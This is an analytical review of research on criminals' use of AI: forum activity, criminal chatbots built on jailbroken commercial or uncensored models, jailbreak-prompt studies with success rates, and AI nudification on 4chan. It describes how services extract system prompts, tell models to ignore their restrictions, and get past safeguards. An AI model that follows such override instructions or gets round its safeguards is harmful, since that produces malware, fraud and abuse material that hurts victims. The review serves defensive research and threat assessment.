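People who run networks of fake accounts have always had to make them look human, and they quickly saw that AI could help. Hughes and colleagues count disguising automated activity among the areas where AI has helped most. Bot operators already knew how to avoid attention, and language models gave them more varied text to post. The operators still do much of the work by hand, introducing automated content slowly so that platforms do not ban them.

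Before 2026, forum members hardly discussed using agents for the administrative side of crime, such as setting up servers, managing infected computers or cashing out. In the first half of 2026 they did discuss agents, mostly for routine maintenance and for running bots, and there is evidence of sustained use for bots. They also talked more about racks of real mobile phones and connections routed through household internet lines, both of which make fake accounts look genuine.

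Other posts show only an interest in using AI. Dupont and colleagues quote a July 2025 advertisement in which a member of Exploit.in wanted to hire a developer to build a program that would create hundreds or thousands of Twitter accounts a day, using AI to solve the site's human-verification puzzles.

### Romance scams and identity checks

Romance fraudsters use AI to handle more conversations at once, to make a few conversations more convincing, and to get fake accounts past identity checks. The strongest account in the Hughes and colleagues data comes from the seller who answered customers in a cloned voice, but the only evidence of sustained use is his own word. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) describes similar posts from a Sophos review of forums and messaging apps. One user was exploring AI to overcome language barriers and reply quickly to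 victims, and another described making fake audio and video for romance-fraud profiles.

AI has also made this business harder. Fraudsters believe that some potential victims now turn to chatbots for romance and that others have become suspicious of anything that seems automated. In 2025, one member advised someone working with a real woman to advertise that she was real and charge more.

Forum members had less practical discussion about using deepfakes to defraud companies. Hughes and colleagues found that members mostly speculated or repeated news stories, and suspect that more professional groups do this work elsewhere. Dupont and colleagues, who had access to more exclusive forums, found people building AI telephone callers. One seller on Exploit.in offered a caller that would talk to victims "exactly like a real person". On Dread, a member developing a similar tool offered test recordings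 and asked how to make it respond faster. The request is better evidence than the advertisement because the developer admitted a specific fault, which shows a serious attempt.

The evidence shows at most that people have tried to pass identity checks with deepfakes. Hughes and colleagues saw people discuss using deepfaked images and video to verify accounts, especially those who set up fake profiles on large social sites. They did not report how often it worked.

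### Reselling AI accounts

Forum members trade heavily in access to mainstream AI services. Some run into usage limits and want a cheap premium account, while others need a new account after a ban. In June 2025, a seller quoted by Dupont and colleagues offered Google accounts with an AI subscription, normally $250 a month, for $80 each.

By 2026, resellers were also selling access by the token, the small unit of text that AI companies charge for. Pogorelec reports that one charged $0.053 per million input tokens for GLM, a Chinese model, about a twentieth of the official price of $1.12. The low price does not prove theft, because anyone can download GLM and run it.

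Other offers depend on theft. A seller on a restricted forum advertised a tool that looks for security weaknesses using stolen API keys, which the buyer supplies. These keys let a program use a company's model and bill the keys' owners. The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 machines, but Bitsight could not verify this.

Forum posts show a well-established trade in AI accounts. Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in 2026 in scams that offered fake access to Claude, and such scams work only if people are used to buying real access. The posts rarely show what buyers use their accounts for, which could be ordinary coding.

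### Does AI help beginners or experts?

Hughes and colleagues argue that AI helps people who already have skills more than it helps beginners. They reason that beginners can already use ready-made scripts, so a chatbot is useful to them only if it provides something better. To get that, a beginner has to know what to ask for and recognise a wrong answer, which takes skills that beginners lack. An experienced programmer has those skills and can use AI to save time.

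One forum member wrote in 2024 that people who do not understand basic programming will not know which part of their code broke, and will struggle even to ask ChatGPT to fix it. In 2026, when many more members were using Claude, the researchers still found plenty of complaints from newcomers who could not get anything useful out of it.

However, how much users need to spot mistakes depends on their tools. In 2024 most people copied code from a chat window and ran it themselves. An agent can run the code, read the error message and try again, so users should have to help less as agents improve.

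The point about ready-made scripts will probably hold up better, but it is weakest for scripts that go out of date quickly. The free ones often no longer work well, so a model that could write a current version on request would save a beginner the price of the paid tool.

Forum members disagree about how much AI helps beginners. Dupont and colleagues quote a French-speaking member with some experience who told others in March 2025 that AI saved him a lot of time and that he was frightened by what a beginner could do with it. They also quote a member on Dread who argued that AI had lowered the barrier only a little and that good malware still required advanced knowledge. He added that he was "probably trying to protect" his job, and wondered whether AI was already better than most members.

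His admission points to a bias in the evidence. Technical skill brings status on hacking forums, so skilled members have a reason to insist that it still matters. Forum posts also overrepresent beginners who fail, because they ask for help in public and have more reason to post than beginners who succeed.

Beginners can also benefit without using AI themselves. Palmer reports that some criminals fear AI tools will take work from people who write malware by hand. If coding gets cheaper, as the members in the 2026 update said it was, someone with no skills can hire a programmer for less and commit crimes more easily, even though writing malware is no easier for them.

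On balance, the posts indicate that by mid-2026, few beginners on open forums had shown that AI let them build attack tools they could not otherwise get. They do not rule out that AI made crime easier for beginners in other ways.

### Curiosity, doubt and fear of surveillance

Dupont and colleagues used diffusion of innovations, a theory Everett Rogers developed in the early 1960s, to guide their coding. The theory also covers what people do after they decide to adopt an innovation. They put it to use, then confirm their decision, adapt the innovation to their needs or give it up. People adopt an innovation faster if it has clear advantages, fits their needs and values, and is easy to understand and try out. It also helps if they can see it working for others, which secrecy among criminals makes difficult.

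The six themes came up in these proportions:

| Theme | Share of codes |
|---|---|
| Misuse of mainstream AI | 24.4% |
| Market for criminal AI tools | 22.8% |
| Concerns | 17.6% |
| Criminal innovation | 15.2% |
| Curiosity | 12.0% |
| Learning | 8.0% |

These percentages add up to 100%, so they appear to be shares of all the codes the researchers assigned, although the paper sometimes calls them shares of conversations. The detailed percentages are all consistent with a total of 250 codes. If so, fear for operational security (3.2%) came up about eight times, and scepticism about AI's value about 22 times.

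Forum members who were curious about AI mostly wanted to know which tool to use. ChatGPT came up in 32 of the 61 conversations about legitimate AI products, DeepSeek in 17, Claude in 12 and Grok in 11. Members liked the privacy of models they could run at home, but complained that these were slow and much weaker than commercial ones.

The doubters complained about unreliable code. One XSS member compared using AI to "handing a toddler a power tool" and expecting a masterpiece. Others dismissed criminal chatbots as marketing. These doubts persisted as models improved. Palmer reports that discussion of AI seemed to spike after Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview, which its developers said could rapidly find security flaws. According to Palmer, many forum members thought company executives were overreacting.

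Forum members generally agreed that OpenAI and Anthropic were cooperating with the police. One advised others to treat every new chat as if they were sitting in an investigator's office. Members also suspected that criminal AI services could be police traps, or that the sellers might steal from their customers. One member warned that the maker of an AI phone-fraud tool could let buyers do all the work and send the stolen passwords to himself.

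Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminal use of AI was still at the "experimental curiosity stage" in the first half of 2025. They placed it near the beginning of Rogers's adoption curve, which divides the people who eventually adopt an innovation into innovators (the first 2.5%), early adopters (13.5%), an early majority (34%), a late majority (34%) and laggards (16%).

The conversations can't establish that position on the adoption curve, because it depends on the share of the group that has adopted AI, and a sample of people talking about AI doesn't give that share. A single stage also covers too many activities. By 2024, some forum members were already routinely using AI to mass-produce articles, while the AI negotiators that members discussed for ransomware gangs were still an idea. The researchers' description of what held people back is more convincing than the stage they assigned.

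### Where Dread's users mention AI

Sundriyal and colleagues divided their nine Dread communities into six stages of fraud, from acquiring tools to laundering money. Most of the 1,102 AI mentions (0.30% of all content) were in the early stages.

| Stage | Subject | AI mentions | Share of the stage's content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen cards | 96 | 0.09% |
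| Technique | Fraud methods and refund scams | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Banks | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Money laundering | 5 | 0.04% |

The hacking board accounts for 62% of the mentions. The paper's text reports 86% in the first three stages, but the numbers in its table give 97%.

Execution and extraction together have only eight mentions of AI, partly because those boards are small. At the average rate for all nine communities, they would have had about 52 mentions, and at the lower rate of the stolen-card boards, about 17. So the shortage is real, but smaller than the raw comparison of 682 with eight suggests. Relative to their size, the forged-document boards mentioned AI about as often as the fraud-method boards, but some of their 30 mentions may be false matches for "KYC verification", which forgers would discuss anyway.

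The growth figures also need correcting. Sundriyal and colleagues counted 83 mentions in the 58 months before ChatGPT's release and 1,019 afterwards. They divided 1,019 by 35 months to get 29.1 mentions a month, a 20.3-fold increase. But their stated period runs to January 2026, 38 months after the release, which gives 26.8 mentions a month, an increase of about 18.7-fold. The original figure would be right only if the data ended in October 2025.

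The choice of search terms affects the comparison more than the missing three months do. "ChatGPT" alone produced 375 matches, and nobody could have used that name before the product existed, so the increase partly reflects new product names. Someone discussing automated text generation in 2020 would probably not have used any of the words on the list.

Sundriyal and colleagues also report that AI first came up on the banking board 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and on the laundering board after 27 months. They suggest that such delays could give investigators early warning, because new techniques would appear on hacking boards first. But AI was mentioned three times on the banking board and five times on the laundering board, so a single earlier comment could have changed either date by a year or more.

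### Little use, or use too ordinary to mention?

All three studies found more interest in AI than evidence that it had transformed crime. They also found that people mostly talk about mainstream models. ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* similarly reports that most forum users try to get malicious results from existing models, which is cheaper than building their own.

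The studies disagree about where AI matters most. On Dread, people mention it mainly on the hacking board. Hughes and colleagues found the most practical use in spam, bots and money-making schemes, while Dupont and colleagues saw more scope for new uses in fraud than in malware. Benoît Dupont predicts in Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* that fraudsters will profit from AI sooner than malware writers, partly because individuals have less AI-based protection than organisations.

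These findings are compatible, because a count of mentions does not measure use. Hackers like to discuss technology, so they may mention AI often without relying on it, while a spammer who uses it every day may have nothing new to say about it. There is a hint of this in the Dread data. Posts about AI on the stolen-card boards received a median of eight comments, compared with four for other posts, but those on the hacking board received no more comments than usual. Sundriyal and colleagues infer that AI was still a novelty to card thieves but had become routine for hackers.

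They offer three explanations for why AI is hardly mentioned in discussions of the later stages of fraud: AI may be of little use there, it may not have reached those stages yet, or the people involved may not discuss their work on a semi-public forum. Posts on the banking board tend to be short and get few replies, so members may not say which tools they use. That explanation works less well for the laundering board, which has the liveliest discussions of all nine communities. Its members discuss their problems at length but hardly ever mention AI.

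Hughes and colleagues argue that a lack of forum discussion about AI usually means criminals are making little use of it. If AI gave them a big advantage, someone would sell a service based on it, write a tutorial or boast about it. Markets for such services have formed on forums around earlier inventions, and the researchers did see this kind of activity around spam and romance scams.

In the researchers' own data, threads on automating articles peaked early and then declined steadily. The researchers think this happened because members shared their strategies, settled on what worked and had less to discuss. If so, successful use produced a burst of discussion followed by a decline. There was almost no such burst about agents for criminal logistics before 2026, which is better evidence of little use than a decline would have been.

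But a burst is likely only when criminals need something the legitimate market does not provide. When members asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces, others generally told them to use a mainstream company's agent. Someone who uses Claude to write a customer database can read the official instructions and has no reason to ask a criminal forum for help. Counts of forum posts are most likely to miss general-purpose uses like this.

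Mentions can also fall while a crime continues. In the Bitsight data, talk of AI grew by 45% between February and August 2026, while mentions of ransomware fell by 49%. Pogorelec attributes part of that fall to police takedowns and moves to closed channels. Talk of AI could fall for the same reasons, especially among people who fear surveillance.

Evidence from victims' networks can reveal criminals' use of AI even if they never post about it on forums. Sophos (2026), drawing partly on its own investigations, reports that criminals are making AI part of their everyday work. Compare the Cloud's *Sophos finds AI compressing cyberattack timelines from weeks to days* (2026) describes one attacker in that report who ran 12 AI agents inside a victim's network to write and test attack tools.

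## Do the criminal chatbots and jailbreak prompts in circulation work?

Some work, but usually less well than their sellers and fans say. Nearly all the criminal chatbots that researchers have examined ran on a mainstream or freely downloadable model, so they were at best about as capable as that model. Many jailbreak prompts shared in early 2023 got forbidden answers from the chatbots of the time, but most of those that researchers retested had largely stopped working by November. Investigators have tested the products on sale in 2026 much less thoroughly.

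A seller's advertisement is an unverified claim, and its screenshots may not come from the product on sale. A forum user who writes that a jailbreak prompt "still works" is also making an unverified claim, based on their own results with one version of one model. To check such claims, investigators need to find out whether buyers receive anything, which model writes the answers, whether it answers harmful requests, whether the resulting code or message works, and whether the product is better than the tools buyers already had. Few investigators go as far as running the code.

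### Fourteen services from 2023

The most thorough test of criminal chatbots is now several years old. Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Malla*, searched nine underground marketplaces and forums for 145 keywords related to language models. They collected 13,353 listings from November 2022 to October 2023, filtered them with GPT-4 and checked the remainder by hand. Only 25 listings advertised a malicious service that used a language model. These listings came from 11 sellers and covered 14 services.

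The researchers obtained nine of the 14. They asked for free samples first, received two, and paid for the other seven with their university's ethics approval. The sellers of WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT took payment and sent nothing. The seller of DarkBERT became suspicious when the researchers asked how well it performed, and refused to deal with them.

To test the nine services, Lin and colleagues copied 21 requests for malicious code, five for phishing emails and five for phishing pages from the screenshots in the advertisements. They submitted each request to each service three times. The choice of requests favoured the sellers, who had picked these tasks to show off their products. Code passed if it compiled, meaning that standard programming software accepted it as a valid program. An email passed if a general audience could easily read it, and a web page passed if a browser could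 display it.

| Service | Price | Model behind it | Code that compiled | Readable phishing emails | Phishing pages that displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | GPT-3.5 (inferred) | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | Davinci-003 (inferred) | 65% | 87% | 33% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | Davinci-003 | 57% | 93% | 20% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | Davinci-002 | 52% | 100% | 13% |
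| CodeGPT | Forum tokens | Not stated | 29% | 27% | 13% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | GPT-3.5 | 22% | 13% | 13% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored (inferred) | 21% | 87% | 0% |
| MakerGPT | Forum tokens | Not stated | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | GPT-3.5 | 5% | 0% | 27% |

Price was a poor guide to quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month and did worse than the $10 Evil-GPT at all three tasks. BadGPT, XXXGPT and EscapeGPT all seem to have used GPT-3.5, but their success rates for code ranged from 5% to 67%, so the instructions that each seller added probably made a large difference.

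To test whether code that compiled also worked, Lin and colleagues set up a copy of VICIdial, a call-centre program with two publicly documented flaws, and attacked it with the code the services had written for those flaws. Of 50 programs, 22 compiled and none worked. Most of them only printed a description of the flaw or fetched a web page about it. They then tried 39 compiled programs, including these 22, on practice software with deliberate weaknesses. Seven succeeded, which shows that the services could reproduce textbook attacks but could not adapt them to a real product.

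The tools did better at writing simpler malware. Two security professionals read 30 code samples that had compiled and passed VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. They judged that 26 had a malicious function, such as deleting files or stealing browser cookies. However, passing a scan does not show that a program would escape detection while running on a victim's computer.

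The chatbots' phishing material was less convincing than what criminals already had. Lin and colleagues showed a mix of genuine and fake emails and web pages to 83 people in the United States, who recognised 78% of the chatbots' phishing emails, compared with 69% of those from before the chatbot era. For web pages, the figures were 73% and 58%. The participants were suspicious of genuine emails too, and mistook 93 of 250 for phishing.

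The email result depends heavily on the five requests from the advertisements. About 77% of the chatbots' emails urgently demanded account details, money or something similar, compared with 30% of the older emails. Most of the older emails tried to start a conversation or get the reader to open an attachment. The chatbots might have written subtler emails if asked to.

Lin and colleagues also looked for signs that anyone had used the services' output in real attacks. They compared it with VirusTotal's records, with 71 phishing emails and with 36,343 phishing pages, and found no match. This is weak evidence that nobody used the output, because a chatbot writes something slightly different each time and the code check could find only exact copies.

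By March 2024, only four of the nine services still worked, but 24 of the 25 listings were still online, so a researcher who counted only listings would have seen almost no change. Three of the services had stopped working because OpenAI retired the older Davinci models they depended on.

### Finding the model behind the name

A developer's options depend on which model a criminal chatbot uses. A company can close the accounts of a wrapper that sends requests to its servers, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. Researchers identify the model in several ways:

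- They read the product's code. WolfGPT and Evil-GPT came as source code, which showed which OpenAI models they used.
- They watch the traffic between the chatbot and its server. EscapeGPT's traffic included the label of a GPT-3.5 model.
- They compare the chatbot's answers with those of known models. Lin and colleagues trained a classifier to tell six models apart, with a precision and recall of 87%. It could only choose among those six, so it would have misidentified a product that used a seventh.
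- They ask the chatbot. This is weak evidence, because models can be wrong about their own identity and sellers can script the answer.
- They ask the company that owns the model, which can check its own records.

The chatbot Xanthorox shows why it helps to combine methods. Its developer has advertised it on dark-web forums since February 2025, for $300 a month, as a custom-built model that runs on private servers and depends on no outside company. Sancho, Ciancaglini and Gariuolo tested it for the security company Trend Micro in *The Devil Reviews Xanthorox*. They readily obtained its system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model, by asking the chatbot for it. The prompt included a jailbreak, which a developer with their own uncensored model would have little reason to include. The chatbot's replies also identified the underlying model as Google's Gemini Pro. Trend Micro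 sent the findings to Google, which confirmed that Xanthorox had been accessing Google's models in breach of the company's rules.

The testers asked Xanthorox for a program that loads hidden code and another that disguises scripts, and they found both effective and well explained. But Xanthorox could not search the internet and had no information about reasonably recent software flaws. The testers did not try phishing pages, because the seller threatened to close the account of anyone who made them.

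Sancho and colleagues think this caution comes from depending on Google. A wrapper's operator has to stop customers from doing anything blatant enough for the model's owner to notice. Buyers get a strong model with restrictions that the advertisement does not mention.

### What became of WormGPT

WormGPT was one of the first criminal chatbots to become widely known, and its name remained in use after the product ended. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, dates its launch to July 2023. Ciancaglini and Sancho's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* dates it to March. WormGPT reportedly used GPT-J 6B, a small open model. Its creator said he had trained it further on malware code, descriptions of attacks and phishing templates, but his word is the only evidence for this.

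In August 2023, Krebs on Security (2023) reported that the creator of WormGPT, a 23-year-old Portuguese programmer, had begun to restrict what customers could do with it because they were trying to make ransomware and phishing scams. He later announced that he was closing the project and blamed media attention.

Lin and colleagues traced $28,325 in cryptocurrency payments to WormGPT between 20 July and 12 September 2023. The payments show demand, but they are poor evidence that the product was any good, since the researchers paid and received nothing, and several forum members complained of the same.

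Other sellers soon took over the WormGPT name. Ciancaglini and Sancho found several Telegram channels and chatbots using it, and think it very unlikely that any of them descend from the original. They are suspicious of one operation's claim to have raised more than $3 million from 147 investors. The Record reported that the security company Cato had found WormGPT variants on sale in 2025 that were adapted from xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral.

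This creates a problem for anyone who monitors forums by keyword. Posts about WormGPT from 2023 and 2025 may concern products that share only a name, but a chart of mentions would count them together. Readers can also learn little from a member's praise or complaints about WormGPT unless they know which version the member bought.

### Kriminal and Luciferus

Two products from the summer of 2026 illustrate the main ways of supplying a criminal chatbot. The sellers of Kriminal rent access to other companies' models, while the sellers of Luciferus probably run a model they downloaded.

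Kriminal's sellers advertise it on a cybercrime network as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API" (an API lets programs use a company's model). Paid plans cost from $12.99 to $99 a month. The website offers help with writing exploits and compiling files on individuals, and one of its named assistants specialises in building false identities. It also displays figures of more than 2,300 active users, more than 18,400 messages and 99% of questions answered.

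ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* examined the code that the chatbot's website sends to visitors' browsers. The code lists Grok as the main engine for all chats, with Llama and Mistral models for specialised tasks. When the investigators asked the chatbot to drop its persona, its reply identified it as Grok 4, made by xAI. It also revealed its system prompt, which contains an instruction to ignore the model's restrictions.

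The evidence is weaker for Anthropic's Claude, which the code lists as an option for long documents. Todd points out in *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* that the code does not show how Kriminal got access to Claude, and the chatbot's answers did not confirm that it used Claude. The code also lists only Grok 3 models, although the chatbot called itself Grok 4, so customers may be getting an older model than it claims.

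ThreatDown published no test of how well Kriminal works, no comparison of its answers with those of ordinary Grok, and nothing on whether any exploit it wrote succeeded. A model may keep its safeguards even when its system prompt tells it to drop them. ThreatDown's evidence therefore shows that criminals can buy access to some version of Grok, but not, as it warns, that they can now buy frontier AI for $12.99 a month.

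The seller's own statistics, if true, are not very alarming. They work out to about eight messages per user, which looks more like curiosity than regular use. SiliconANGLE reported that it was not publicly known whether the suppliers had acted against the accounts behind the service.

Luciferus appeared on the Exploit forum on 24 August 2026. Its seller claimed that it used a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters and answered without moral restrictions. The forum advertisement gave prices of $35 to $75 a month, but the product's website listed $22 to $47.14. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude*, reports that Sophos researchers investigated and could not verify the claims about the model, performance or privacy. They suspected, with low confidence, that Luciferus used one of Alibaba's open Qwen models.

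Sophos researchers tried one harmful request, asking Luciferus on its cheapest plan for a simple remote-access trojan. It replied with code and an explanation in Russian. The researchers did not run the code, so the test shows only that Luciferus answered a direct request for malware once, not that the malware works. Sophos concluded that services like this give less skilled people abilities that only experienced developers used to have. To support that conclusion, someone would have to give Luciferus to beginners and see whether they got a working program that they could not have found for free.

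Luciferus has one clear advantage over Kriminal if it runs on a downloaded model, because no AI company can then close its account or block its jailbreak. Ciancaglini and Sancho judged at the end of 2025 that such uncensored models were less powerful than a commercial one like Gemini, and that most sellers still relied on jailbreaking commercial models. As downloadable models improve, sellers will have less reason to depend on commercial ones.

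### Why pay for a criminal chatbot?

Customers can often get much the same thing for free. KawaiiGPT, which security companies reported on in November 2025, is a free program that passes requests to DeepSeek, Gemini and Kimi models. People can also download an uncensored model. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified more than 11,000 such models, some with over a million downloads, and found them in hundreds of malicious applications. It also found forum members sharing scripts as cheap alternatives to paid criminal chatbots. These alternatives may help explain why, according to ReliaQuest, forum users now discuss purpose-built criminal models less often than other kinds.

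In a separate count in July 2026, ThreatDown found 6,644 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, that their publishers had labelled with words like "uncensored" or "unfiltered", according to SiliconANGLE. People had downloaded them more than 22 million times in 30 days. The total is lower than the 2025 count because ThreatDown counted only models with such labels, while *Consiglieres in the Shadow* also traced models through the data and other models their makers had used.

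Neither count measures crime, because one person may download a model many times and plenty of people want an uncensored model for erotic role-play or fiction. The figures do show that models that rarely refuse are easy to find, so the sellers' main promise, the absence of restrictions, is worth very little. A paid service would have to offer something more, such as a stronger model, convenience or useful tools.

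### Jailbreak prompts from hobbyists

Jailbreak communities give away the kind of text that some criminal sellers charge for. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and in two public datasets. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because users had labelled them that way. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts by hand and agreed almost completely about which were jailbreaks.

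Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once, but 28 kept working on jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The most productive one posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly moved on from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

The researchers sorted the jailbreak prompts into 131 groups with similar wording, which they call "communities". They took five prompts from each of the 11 largest groups and combined each prompt with 390 questions. GPT-4 had written the questions, 30 for each of 13 uses that OpenAI's rules prohibited or restricted, including fraud, malware and hate speech but also legal and financial advice. The researchers ran each combination five times, for a total of 107,250 tests per model, and counted an attempt as successful if the model answered the question instead of refusing or evading it.

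The average jailbreak succeeded 68.5% of the time against the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and the best one succeeded 99.8% of the time. GPT-4 was no more resistant. But GPT-3.5 also answered 41% of the questions when researchers asked them directly, without a jailbreak, so the jailbreaks account for only part of these success rates.

The effect of jailbreaks varied by subject. They raised the success rate from 0.7% to 63.2% for questions about fraud and from 8.7% to 64.0% for malware. For political lobbying they lowered it from 96.7% to 89.6%, because some jailbreaks gave the model a role so odd that it refused to write ordinary campaign emails. Dolly, an open model, answered 85.7% of the questions without a jailbreak, so jailbreaks were almost unnecessary.

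### How long did the prompts last?

Shen and colleagues repeated the test on two later versions of GPT-3.5. They also tested 129 jailbreaks from the smaller families.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | Asked directly | Large families, average | Large families, best prompt | Small families, average | Small families, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
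| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The jailbreaks worked almost as well in June as in March, but mostly failed on the November version of the model. By then, adding an average jailbreak to a question made the model less likely to answer it. The model even refused to add one and one when the sum followed one of these prompts. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had added a defence that recognised the jailbreaks themselves, whatever the question.

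Small changes to the wording of the prompts weakened that defence, and the best success rate rose again, to as much as 85.7%. Three prompts from the small families still worked more than 80% of the time without any changes. These exceptions matter more than the average to a determined attacker, who can try many prompts and keep the best one.

The larger families of jailbreak prompts circulated for 208 days on average and the smaller ones for 42. One of the most effective prompts had been online for more than 240 days. However, a prompt can stay online after it has stopped working, just as the advertisements in the Malla study outlasted the services. The only way to know whether a prompt still works is to test it on the current model.

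All of these results concern models that companies have long since replaced. Cisco Talos' more recent *Keep going bro, you've got this* examines how attackers actually used AI. The security research team saw no sophisticated jailbreaks. Most of the time, a simple assurance from the attacker was enough to get past safeguards. When a model refused one attacker's request, he switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task.

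These observations can't be compared directly with Shen and colleagues' percentages, because they come from particular attackers rather than a fixed set of questions. But they suggest that elaborate prompts may play a smaller part in real attacks than in jailbreak communities. An evaluator who tested only famous jailbreaks could miss both of the easier routes these attackers took.

### An answer is not the same as help

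Shen and colleagues' definition of success does not ensure that the answers could cause harm, although they wrote that it does. If someone asks how to build a network of hijacked computers and the model lists specific steps, the test counts a success even if the steps are wrong. The attack programs in the Malla study that compiled but failed on the real product show how far a specific answer can be from a working one.

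Some jailbreaks make wrong answers more likely. The prompts in two of the largest families included an instruction to make up an answer if the model did not have one. A model that obeyed would confidently invent an answer, which would be counted in the test as a success. Other prompts required profanity in every sentence. Given one of these and a question about joint pain, the model suggested painkillers or perhaps cutting off one's arms. The answer clearly broke OpenAI's rules, but it would not have helped anyone do anything.

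Even a correct answer may not interest criminals, because GPT-4 wrote the test questions from a description of OpenAI's rules, not from criminals' requests. Much of what forum members say they do with AI, such as filling websites with text, needs no jailbreak.

A more useful test would give people a task that criminals attempt and measure the uplift. The UK AI Security Institute's fraud test came closer because it compared the answers with a web search. Running the code in a safe copy of the target, as Lin and colleagues did, shows whether it works more clearly than any grader's opinion.

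High success rates matter even when the answers provide no real help, because they show that a safeguard has failed. A more capable model behind the same broken safeguard may give answers that work. The chatbots in the Malla study failed mainly because GPT-3.5 and its contemporaries were poor at writing exploits, so their failure is no reason to expect a jailbroken model of 2026 to fail too.

### From hobbyist to criminal

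Lin and colleagues recovered part of the hidden instructions behind EscapeGPT and found that they closely resembled a hobbyist's prompt already available for free on a public jailbreak site. EscapeGPT's customers were apparently paying $64.98 a month for those instructions and access to GPT-3.5. The researchers also found that free public jailbreaks could produce malicious content very similar to that of the paid services.

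Hobbyists' prompts also spread through websites where people can package a jailbreak with a model as a ready-made chatbot, so its users don't need to know what a jailbreak is. On two of these sites, Poe and FlowGPT, Lin and colleagues found 198 chatbots that produced malicious code, phishing emails or phishing pages on request. Those on FlowGPT had an average usage count of about 10,600, compared with about 3,850 for a sample of 100 popular ordinary chatbots.

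The usage figures show that a large audience had access to these chatbots, but they don't measure how many people used them for crime. The researchers selected chatbots by first looking for sexual or otherwise unsuitable text in the descriptions, then keeping any that gave at least one valid response to a malicious request in three attempts. Many of the visitors may therefore have come for uncensored role-play and never asked for malware.

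Developers who want to collect jailbreaks early, for instance to retrain their detectors, will find some of them months late if they watch only public sites. In Shen and colleagues' data, jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites 23 days later on average. One family took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because the people who shared it had asked others to keep it off public platforms, where AI companies might notice it.

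## What has monitoring of sexual-image abuse communities revealed and changed?

Researchers who monitor image-abuse communities can observe harm directly, as well as interest and attempts. Nudification means using AI to turn a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image, and making and posting such an image already harms the person in it. The request and the finished image often appear in the same thread, whereas hacking forum posts about AI-written malware rarely include the malware.

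Monitoring of sexual-image abuse communities has found that the people who make the images rely heavily on downloadable models, and that most requests on one large board are for pictures of people who are not famous. It is harder to show that this monitoring changed anything. Companies have mostly restricted their tools after press coverage or public anger, and users have often moved to other tools or sites.

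### Requests and results on 4chan

In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied a board on the anonymous discussion site 4chan where people ask strangers to make sexual images for them. They copied 3,661 threads from the 41 days between 27 January and 8 March 2026, containing 80,366 posts and 49,874 image and video files.

The researchers first used software to discard images with no sexual content, such as the ordinary photographs that people attach to requests. A commercial detector then identified 13,539 images as AI-generated. It tends to miss photographs in which AI has altered only one part, so the researchers trained their own detector for these, which found another 2,363. They also checked a random sample of 200 videos by hand, found that more than 98% were AI-generated sexual content, and so counted all 8,203 videos. The total was 24,105 images and videos.

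The researchers had only 206 images for developing their own detector, so its perfect validation score is weak evidence of how well it works. But the total hardly depends on the detector, since 21,742 items remain without it.

The researchers then used a program based on Google's Gemini to classify whether each item showed a celebrity, counting any influencer with more than 10,000 followers on one platform. They also used the program on the requests.

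| | Celebrities | Private individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Share of videos | 39.7% | 60.3% |
| Requests | 4,261 | 12,615 |
| Requests that got a response | 1,074 (25.2%) | 2,740 (21.7%) |

Private individuals appeared in 55.8% of the items, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. The choice of site probably explains much of this difference, which Cui and colleagues describe as a shift away from celebrities. Earlier research examined MrDeepFakes, which allowed only celebrities as targets, and the 4chan board has no such rule. Counts from the same board several years apart would be better evidence of a change.

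The program also misclassified 12 of the 100 images in the researchers' test. If it made mistakes at that rate, and every mistake was a celebrity it had failed to recognise, private individuals would account for only about 44% of the items. The requests are stronger evidence because almost 75% were for private individuals, and the same correction would still leave about 63%.

Cui and colleagues go further and conclude that users mostly target people in their own social circles. Their software could not detect whether a requester knew the person in the picture. However, some image makers asked requesters for the person's name and how they knew her, which suggests that many requesters knew the people they targeted.

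### Which tools did people use?

Cui and colleagues used the commercial detector's top prediction to estimate which model had made each image or video. The detector attributed 42.4% of the wholly generated images to the Stable Diffusion family and 15.3% to Flux. It attributed 66.5% of the videos to Alibaba's Wan and 7.3% to Tencent's Hunyuan. Anyone can download these models and run them without a filter. Together they account for about 58% of the images and 74% of the videos, so the evidence that open models dominate is stronger for video. The figures exclude partly altered photographs because the detector often misclassifies them as real.

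The researchers saw only a few cases of people bypassing the limits of mainstream tools. But they were studying a request board, and people who can get an image from a chatbot have no reason to ask a stranger for it. The low count therefore does not show that mainstream tools play little part in the abuse.

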